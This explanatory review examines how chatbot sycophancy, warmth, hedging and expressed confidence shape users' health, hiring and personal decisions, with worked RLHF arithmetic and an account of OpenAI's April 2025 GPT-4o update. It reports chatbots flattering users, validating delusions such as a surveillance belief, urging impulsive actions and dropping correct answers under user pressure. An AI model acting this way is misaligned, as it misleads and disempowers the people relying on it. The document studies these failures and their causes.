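# How a chatbot's tone, confidence and deference affect its users' decisions in health, education, hiring and mental-health support

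## What a chatbot's manner is and how its effects are measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Many people now consult chatbots before making decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or whom to interview for a job. A chatbot's manner is the way it words its answers, as distinct from the facts and advice in them. Researchers in computer science, psychology and economics study how much manner alone changes what people do, and whether it leaves them better or worse off.

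Suppose someone has had a sore throat for three days without a fever. They ask a chatbot whether to get antibiotics, and add that they think they need them. One chatbot might answer: "This is a viral infection. Antibiotics don't work on viruses. It will clear up within a week; see a doctor if it doesn't." Another might answer: "This is probably viral, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. It should clear up within a week, though I can't be sure without an examination; see a doctor if it doesn't." A third might answer: "That sounds miserable, and you're quite right to be thinking about antibiotics! This is a viral infection, so they wouldn't work on it. It will clear up within a week, and if it doesn't, trust your instincts and see a doctor."

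The diagnosis and the advice are the same each time. The flat answer and the hedged one differ in expressed confidence, which is how sure the wording makes an answer sound, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, like "probably" here. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that readers take a plain, unhedged statement as a confident assertion, so the flat answer sounds certain even without the word "certainly".

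The third answer differs in tone because it is warm, meaning friendly, empathetic or caring. It also shows slight deference, which means giving way to the user's stated view, wish or claimed authority, but the user still learns that antibiotics won't work. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreement or praise that follows what the user wants to hear rather than what the evidence supports.

### Where manner shades into content

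Deference usually changes what a chatbot says as well as how it says it. A more agreeable chatbot could tell someone with a sore throat that some sore throats are bacterial, that antibiotics treat those, and that a doctor can test for them. All of that is true, but it leaves the person with a different impression because it omits how common viral sore throats are.

Experiments on agreement often have trouble separating a chatbot's manner from the content of its answers. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people talk with chatbots about political topics. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The researchers traced this effect to a one-sided presentation of facts, and found that validation explained only why people enjoyed the conversations. *AI Pandering*, which studied chatbots' answers to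 people of differing politics, found differences in both manner and content. The chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, which is purely a matter of manner, and also recommended different news sources.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a number game to isolate the effect of how a chatbot selects facts. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then offered more sequences. When it chose even numbers that also fitted the player's own guess (such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "goes up by two"), 8.4% of players found the rule, compared with 29.5% when it chose even numbers at random. The matching sequences were all true examples of the rule, but players took them for a fair sample when they had been chosen to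 fit the guess. The paper proves that a perfectly rational reasoner who did not know how the chatbot chose the examples would make the same mistake.

Researchers can test tone and agreement separately. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote replies to people in a quarrel that either endorsed the person's behaviour or did not, each in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement made readers feel more in the right, but style had no significant effect on that judgement. However, endorsing replies in such studies tend to differ from the others in more than endorsement. In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other party to the quarrel or that person's perspective.

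Hedges have a milder version of the problem. "Probably viral" is a way of speaking, but it is also a claim about likelihood, and the user learns something from it if it is accurate. Whether a hedge helps users depends on that accuracy.

### From wording to outcome

A chatbot's wording affects someone's health or career only through a chain of steps. The wording gives the user an impression of the chatbot, which makes them more or less ready to act on its advice. They then rely on the advice or don't, and make a decision, which has an outcome. An effect can stop at any step. The person with the sore throat may love the warm chatbot but still do what their sister tells them. Or they may get the antibiotics and recover on the same day as they would have without them.

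Reliance here means acting on the chatbot's advice, not saying one trusts it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They treat trust as an attitude towards a whole system that is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math", yet students in the same study described it as the only help available at two in the morning. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

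Stated intentions are a somewhat better measure than trust ratings, but they do not record actual decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of tools for industrial work, measures "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use a system for later tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to apologise, which does not show whether they would do so. Researchers sometimes have little choice but to use self-reports. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that appropriate reliance is hard even to define as behaviour in health information seeking, and it measures people's confidence in their own judgement of when to rely on a chatbot.

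Measuring only a chatbot's accuracy or its users' ratings can mislead, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. Three had instructions on how to treat the user's views, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had none. On neutral knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54.3%. When a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the objective version gave it lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other versions received, so a company that relied on those ratings would drop its most reliable version. The difference in accuracy did not show up in users' work either. Among 198 other people who used the four versions for feedback on their emails, the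 quality of the final emails did not differ detectably, possibly because the emails were short and fairly easy.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann studied 1,500 people in 30 decision environments. The chatbot flattered users and disproportionately offered considerations that supported the side they already leaned towards. On average, users' choices moved away from those leanings, contrary to what the vast majority of surveyed experts had predicted. Someone who scored only the chatbot's text would probably have got the direction of its effect on choices wrong.

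### What accepting more or less advice does to accuracy

Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. For a decision with two options, such as seeing a doctor or waiting at home, simple arithmetic connects both to the quality of the final decision. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the chatbot's advice is right, *r* the share of right advice that the user accepts, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The user can end up right by accepting right advice, which happens in *a·r* of all cases. The user can also end up right by rejecting wrong advice, because with only two options the other one must then be correct. That happens in (1 − *a*)·(1 − *w*) of cases. So:

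**final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w)**

This is the accounting that Schoeffer and colleagues use, written in terms of acceptance rates. Take a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, so *a* = 0.8, with invented acceptance rates:

| What the user does | r | w | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Responds to a hedge that falls mostly on wrong answers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
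| Responds to a blanket hedge on every answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Both hedges make the user more cautious. The selective hedge leads the user to reject a little right advice but prevents many errors. The blanket hedge leads the user to reject right and wrong advice at the same rate, and since right advice is four times as common here, accuracy falls sharply. A hedge improves accuracy only if it lowers *w*, the rate at which the user follows wrong advice, by more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as much as it lowers *r*, the rate for right advice. That ratio is 4 for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a very accurate chatbot's hedges need to appear mainly on its wrong answers.

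Schoeffer and colleagues prove that users who cannot tell right advice from wrong never do better, on average, than the AI alone, which here scores 0.80. Even the user with the selective hedge reaches only 0.78, and would have done slightly better by accepting everything. With *r* at 0.85, *w* would need to drop below 0.4 for the user to do better than the AI alone.

Calibration is how closely the confidence that an answer states, or that users perceive in it, matches the share of such answers that are correct. If a chatbot says "definitely" in a hundred answers and "probably" in another hundred, and seventy of each are right, its hedges don't help users tell which answers are more likely to be right. A user who takes the hedges seriously will reject more advice, but the rejected advice will be no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

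Overall accuracy can also hide how users treat the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and consider two changes to its presentation, each of which brings users to 60% accuracy. Under one change, users follow 30% of the advice and reject every wrong recommendation. Under the other, they follow 90% of it and accept every wrong recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore split a user's losses into those caused by following the AI too often or too seldom and those caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. They also weight each mistake by how much harm it does. The formula above treats all mistakes as equal, which is a poor assumption when one is an unnecessary clinic visit and the other is a missed emergency.

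Measuring *r* and *w* is hard because a user who agrees with the chatbot may already have held the same view. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only for cases where the user and chatbot initially disagree. In many experiments, participants answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. This shows when people change their minds, but they may cling to their first answer, and outside the laboratory they often don't form one before asking the chatbot. For some of its data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead estimates changes of mind by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not.

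When a decision has more than two options, classing advice as accepted or rejected is too coarse. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments from a grid with fluid volume on one axis and blood-pressure drugs on the other. Some of those who received poor advice picked a treatment one square away from the recommended one, which helped to preserve the quality of their decisions. Reliance is even harder to measure in conversation, where a chatbot may argue for both options and recommend neither, or shape the user's thinking over many turns. For these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking influence turn by turn and judging reliance by whether users reach their goals.

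### Kinds of study

In a vignette survey, people read a made-up situation and a ready-made reply, then say what they think or would do. Everyone in a group sees the same words, so researchers can change one feature and hold the rest fixed. The drawback is that participants have nothing at stake. Cheng and colleagues tested the same question with vignettes and with live chats about participants' own past conflicts. Sycophantic replies raised people's sense of being in the right by 62% and 43% in the two vignette experiments, and by 25% in the live chats. The live chats differed in other ways too, so the stakes may not explain the whole gap, but it would be unwise to assume that a vignette's effect size holds in real use.

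A randomised chat experiment randomly assigns people to talk to differently instructed chatbots. This is closer to ordinary use, and random assignment means that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the chatbots. It is harder to tell which feature of the chatbots caused the difference, because instructions rarely change only one thing. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions did not separate agreement from warmth and tone, so the low ratings of the objective version could reflect either. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes an MIT project whose researchers name the two separately and adjust both in the chatbot's answers. They use "verbal" sycophancy for flattery and reassurance, and "numerical" sycophancy for a shift in the answer itself towards the user's belief.

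A field trial assigns users to different versions of a chatbot within a working service, where their decisions have real consequences. It is the best way to learn about outcomes, but it is slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results come in. A clinic also cannot assign patients to a version that it expects to harm them.

Researchers can analyze chat transcripts without recruiting participants. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified how users responded in 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. When an answer contained something to check, users asked for support for it or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The rest counted as accepting the answer, which means only that they moved on without a visible objection. This category could include both users who looked the answer up elsewhere and users who fully believed it, and the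 logs don't show what either group decided. Users also weren't randomly assigned to hedged or unhedged answers, so an association between hedging and checking may come from the kinds of questions that attract hedges.

A model-only benchmark has no human participants. Researchers send a model fixed questions, sometimes with a scripted user who pushes back, and score the replies. These benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they suit questions about how the model behaves, such as how often it abandons a right answer. They don't measure what a person would do with the reply.

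Whatever the design, a study's result depends on the comparison group. Suppose that users who decide without a chatbot are right 65% of the time. The user in the table who accepts 90% of everything, and is right 74% of the time, then does worse than with a selectively hedged chatbot but better than with none. A study that made only the first comparison would find harm, and one that made only the second would find a benefit. The first comparison is useful for choosing a chatbot's style, and the second for deciding whether to offer a chatbot at all.

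The effects an experiment finds also depend on which chatbot it uses for comparison. If an agreeable chatbot is compared with one that argues back, a difference in their effects could come from the agreement or from the arguing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by using a neutral chatbot as the main comparison and adding a challenging one in two of its studies. An off-the-shelf model is not neutral in that sense. The uninstructed version in Naveed and Fain's benchmarks sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of two-option questions where an indifferent model would score about 50%. An experiment that uses such a model as its control therefore compares a sycophantic chatbot with a somewhat less sycophantic one.

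## Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A model can side with its users most of the time without being told to, as the uninstructed version in Naveed and Fain's benchmarks did. Much of that tendency comes from training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, after which it can write like a textbook, a sales page or an angry forum post. They then train it to behave like an assistant. This later stage, called post-training, largely determines how confident, warm and agreeable its ordinary answers are.

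OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal replies written by people or other models. The model then writes its own replies to prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, is safe and pleases users.

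### How a slight preference becomes a habit

One common reward signal comes from people who compare replies. Take the person with a sore throat who thinks they need antibiotics. A rater reads two possible replies, one agreeing and one correcting the mistake, and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a separate program that gives every reply a score, *r*. They fit the scores so that the gap between two replies predicts which one raters will choose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the widely used version of the formula:

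**probability that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))**

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted split between them is even, and a wider gap makes it more lopsided. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

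Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, so that its score is about 0.41 higher than the correcting one's. Suppose also that the model agreed with such mistakes in 20% of its replies before this training, which makes the odds of agreement 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by 1.5 (the raters' 60 to 40) raised to the power β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Replies that agree with the mistake |
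|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 94% |

The raters were fairly evenly divided between replies that agreed with the user and replies that didn't, but the model can end up agreeing almost every time. This is because training pushes it towards the higher-scoring reply even when the difference in scores is small, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect.

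By the same arithmetic, if raters chose the correction 60% of the time, training at β = 10 would cut agreement to under half a percent. So preference training produces sycophancy only if the scores favour agreement, and there is evidence that they often do. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift.

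Even if corrections score higher on average, training can still make a chatbot agree with users more often. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 3. Agreeing replies then average 0.3. Light training (β = 0.5) reduces their share of all replies from 20% to 17%, but stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 58%, because it favors the highest-scoring replies much more heavily. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would miss the increase.

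Researchers disagree about whether better training can fix sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data will fix it, because a choice between two replies doesn't show whether the rater preferred one for being better or for being more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, and derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This seems to answer the objection, but a practical version would need to recognise false beliefs, or it would also penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right.

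### Why training can also favour confident wording

Shapira and colleagues prove their main result for any measurable feature of a reply, so it applies to confident wording too. A rater who can't check a diagnosis may take "This is a viral infection" as a sign of knowledge and a hedged version as a sign of doubt. If the reward model learns that preference, training will remove hedges.

In a hypothetical example, a model hedges half of its wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones, and raters prefer unhedged wording 55% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. After training on these preferences at β = 10, the model hedges about 12% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. A hedge is still a useful warning, but about 88% of the wrong answers now come without one.

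How far this happens in practice depends on what raters prefer and on whether another reward signal penalizes confident errors. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites research that fits the prediction. It found that language models tend not to express uncertainty and that this increases people's reliance on them, but it doesn't follow that raters caused the tendency.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

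The best-documented case of training changing a chatbot's manner is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided by 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The change quickly removed much of the problem. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

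OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, the company said the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

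A small shift in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.4 above an agreeing reply, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 0.6 above the correction. With weights of 70% and 30%, the correction scores 0.1 higher overall, but with equal weights the agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher. At β = 10, a model that started by agreeing with 20% of users' mistakes would end at 8% with the 70/30 weights and 40% with equal weights, although neither signal had changed.

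In OpenAI's tests before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though its written policy already discouraged it. Expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the update. It has since said that it will treat personality and similar problems as grounds for blocking a release, and it promised to add tests for sycophancy.

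The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs ratings used in training because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings. If people approve of flattery, it will score well in both training and the trial. However, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

### What users approve of

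Users also give higher ratings to some conversations that could leave them worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

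Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but less than 1% of those about software. The two most common ways the chatbot risked distorting beliefs involved its manner as well as its content. The first was sycophantic validation, such as replying "CONFIRMED" to someone who believed they were under surveillance. The second was false precision, such as making exact claims about things nobody could know.

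The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values, often because those users had already expressed regret, for example after sending a message the chatbot wrote for them. Users can give a low rating once they notice a bad outcome, but those who have adopted a false belief usually haven't noticed it.

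These ratings don't prove that disempowerment caused the approval. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less validating reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more replies is another way to select more strongly for a high score. If the reward model had strongly preferred disempowering replies, their share would have risen as the number of samples grew, but it barely changed.

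That near-null result matters because it suggests that a developer's reward model need not have the full bias in users' ratings. But the reward model didn't reduce the disempowering replies either, which makes the result less reassuring. The program that classified the replies was also noisy, sometimes giving different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

What people approve of in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection. In a study by Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 52 people donated their chat histories and received an analysis of how often they had asked AI for judgements or decisions on personal questions. They had underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy to find out. The researchers also analysed 95,000 prompts from an earlier experiment and found that people who had talked with sycophantic or biased models made more such requests. A chatbot's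 manner may therefore change what people ask of it, which would also change the conversations developers later collect for training.

### When the model is unsure of its answer

Some of what looks like sycophancy may have another cause. A model that drops its answer when a user objects might have been unsure of it to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this with seven models and multiple-choice questions on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They first put each question, with its ten options, to the model 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4, the one proprietary model). They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the answers:

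**H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)**

Here *p(a)* is the share of runs in which the model chose option *a*. If the model gives the same answer every time, *H* is 0, and the researchers counted it as certain. If it splits evenly between two answers, *H* is 1.

They then asked the question again with only four options, let the model choose, and suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong. The model had to keep its answer or switch. Averaged over the seven models, it switched this often:

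| Subject | All questions | Certain (H = 0) | Uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty affects how often models switch, and for some models the effect is large. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions it was certain about and 77.2% of those it was uncertain about. But leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average rates by only two or three percentage points, so uncertainty explains a fairly small part of the switching overall. On the diagnosis questions, GPT-5.4 switched almost as often when certain (16.6%) as when uncertain (18.1%).

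Guo and colleagues also varied how the user worded the suggestion. In the neutral wording, the user asked the model to consider an alternative option; in the assertive wording, the user said they believed the new option was correct; and in the authoritative wording, the user said that the attending physician, or a panel of senior economists, had just reviewed the question and suggested it. Models generally switched answers more often as the claimed authority rose, but the effect differed by model. For Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, authority raised the switching rate even when the model was certain. For GPT-5.4, it mainly changed how switching increased with uncertainty. Olmo 3.1 32B showed both effects. Models also switched more often when the suggested answer was plausible.

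The researchers call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to post-training. That seems too strong. The rates in the table come from the neutral wording, in which the user expresses no belief for the model to agree with. A bare request to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong. The experiment also tested only post-trained models, so it can't show that post-training caused the switching, as the researchers acknowledge.

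The two explanations can also both be true, because preference training increases sycophancy most where a model's answers already vary. With the raters from the earlier example and β = 10, a model that agreed with a mistake in 20% of its replies before training would do so in 94% afterwards, while one that started at 0.1% would reach only about 5%. A model with better knowledge would therefore be somewhat less sycophantic even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

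An assistant for doctors should sometimes give way, because a doctor's disagreement is evidence it should take into account. Guo and colleagues suggest that a tool for patients should resist correction more firmly, since patients usually lack the expertise to correct it. Their test doesn't show how firmly, because the corrections offered to the model were never right, so a model that refused them all would have got a perfect score.

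### Written policies

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, but these affect a chatbot only if they shape its training or instructions. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often generate training examples from these documents and use them alongside human feedback. OpenAI also uses agreement with its own document, the Model Spec, as one of its reward signals.

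In February 2025 OpenAI described the Spec's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The same version addressed sycophancy, and The Decoder quoted its aim that the model should act like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. The written rule was not enough to prevent sycophancy in the GPT-4o update two months later.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired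 most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask for a one-sided case, but the model should not give one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

So a model may adapt its tone to the user's taste, but it is supposed to agree only when the user explicitly asks it to. The new Spec also warns against models that optimise for "immediate approval" or privately decide what someone "really" wants. In its example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user might later regret sending it, but the user decides whether to send it.

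The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one, but objects to the removal of passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he thinks are much more than matters of style. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. In principle, a rule against flattery is easier to test, but a trait such as honesty might carry over better to cases that no rule covers. Neither document is evidence of how a model actually behaves. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in its own compliance tests.

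### Instructions, settings and memory

Most people use a model through a deployer, an organisation that offers it in a product or service, such as a clinic with a symptom checker. Under OpenAI's Spec, the company sets the outer boundaries, deployers direct the application within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Deployers give their directions mainly through the system prompt, which users usually can't see. One clinic could tell the model to give a single clear recommendation, while another could tell the same model to reassure people and mention uncertainty.

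Such instructions can have large effects. Naveed and Fain's objective and strongly sycophantic chatbots, which behaved very differently under pressure, were the same model with different instructions. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's system prompt also worked within hours, without new training. The company still went ahead with the full rollback, so it evidently did not think new instructions were enough. Developers can also train a model specifically to sound warmer, which changes its manner more deeply than a prompt does.

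Users also have some control over a chatbot's manner. At the time of the GPT-4o episode, ChatGPT let them write custom instructions, and OpenAI planned to offer a choice of default personalities, reasoning that no single default could suit 500 million people. Asking for blunt criticism may reduce flattery. But a user who asks for encouragement may forget, months later, that the chatbot is encouraging because they asked it to be.

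Memory can change a chatbot's manner even when the user hasn't asked for a change. If a chatbot has stored that someone distrusts doctors, or was annoyed the last time it corrected them, it can adjust its answers to please them before they state a view. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Under the 2026 Spec, the model should use past conversations to understand what people want, but should not overgeneralise from them or let them override the details of a request. Someone who tests a chatbot from a new account may therefore see a different manner than a long-standing user does.

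## Expressed confidence and how far people rely on the answer

A person who reads "This is a viral infection" in a chatbot's reply has to guess how likely that is to be true. The reader can't tell whether training removed a hedge from the sentence. The accuracy of the guess depends on how well the wording matches the model's estimate of that likelihood, and on how the reader interprets the wording.

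### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter is a convenient measure of its internal confidence. Its expressed confidence is the confidence stated or implied by its wording, which may be a flat assertion, a hedge or a percentage. Its perceived confidence is how sure it seems to a reader. Researchers often measure this by asking readers how likely the answer is to be right, though a reader can think the model seems sure and still doubt its answer.

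A model's internal confidence can differ greatly from the confidence it expresses. In 2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked each to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). The models' typical ratings ranged from 90 to 100, while their accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. GPT-3.5 rated its confidence at 98 or more for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

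The researchers scored each confidence measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The models' confidence ratings scored between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the probabilities they assigned to their chosen letters scored between 0.71 and 0.87. GPT-4o's answers were right 98% of the time when this probability was above the best cut-off and 66% of the time when it was below. A user who read only the answer couldn't see this probability.

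Letter probabilities work well there because one letter carries the whole answer. In ordinary prose, token probabilities partly measure how common a phrase is: "infection" is a likely word after "viral" whether or not the patient has one. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found this difference in tests of open models in seven languages. They used the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

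**ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|**

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. On multiple-choice questions, letter probabilities had an average error of 0.11. When the prompt gave examples of hedged answers and asked for a phrase describing the model's confidence, their error was 0.28. On questions without answer options, token probabilities did worse (0.54) than the models' own hedges (0.49), though both did poorly.

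Percentages were the least reliable form of expressed confidence in the multiple-choice tests. The models tended to give multiples of five, and sometimes gave a confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. English answers were the best calibrated on average, with French close behind. Differences in accuracy explained only part of the calibration gap between languages, so a chatbot that passes a calibration test in English may still need testing in Hindi.

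Researchers can also ask a model for its confidence separately, out of the user's sight. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied GPT-4.1 as it placed puzzle pieces following a person's instructions. Its token probabilities averaged 0.97 on placements that were right 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its average confidence in the piece it had placed was 0.55, much closer to its actual accuracy. But the two measures were almost equally weak at separating right placements from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.65.

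### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report experiments in which 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants saw only the text, and most lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions themselves. They tended to overestimate accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Their estimates were also less reliable than the models' internal probabilities for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

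Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose them so that the models' internal confidence would be high about as often as low, and as a result the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People who had used a chatbot for easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

That can't explain the second experiment, in which the researchers varied the explanations. They wrote prompts for all nine combinations of three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A chatbot can therefore sound surer just by giving a longer explanation, even if it keeps all its hedges. The researchers also used these data to test the effect of matching the wording to low, medium or high internal confidence. With matched wording, readers'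 estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling which answers were right.

### How much a phrase is worth

A matching phrase has to mean roughly the same thing to the reader as to whoever chose it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, recorded how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Words before the answer | Relied on the answer |
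|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four people. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to attribute to the small sample. By far the most common hedge in the chat models' own output was "I'm not sure". If people respond to it much as they did to the phrase in the first row, few will rely on the answer. That is appropriate when the answer has a 5% chance of being right, but an answer with a 60% chance needs a milder hedge.

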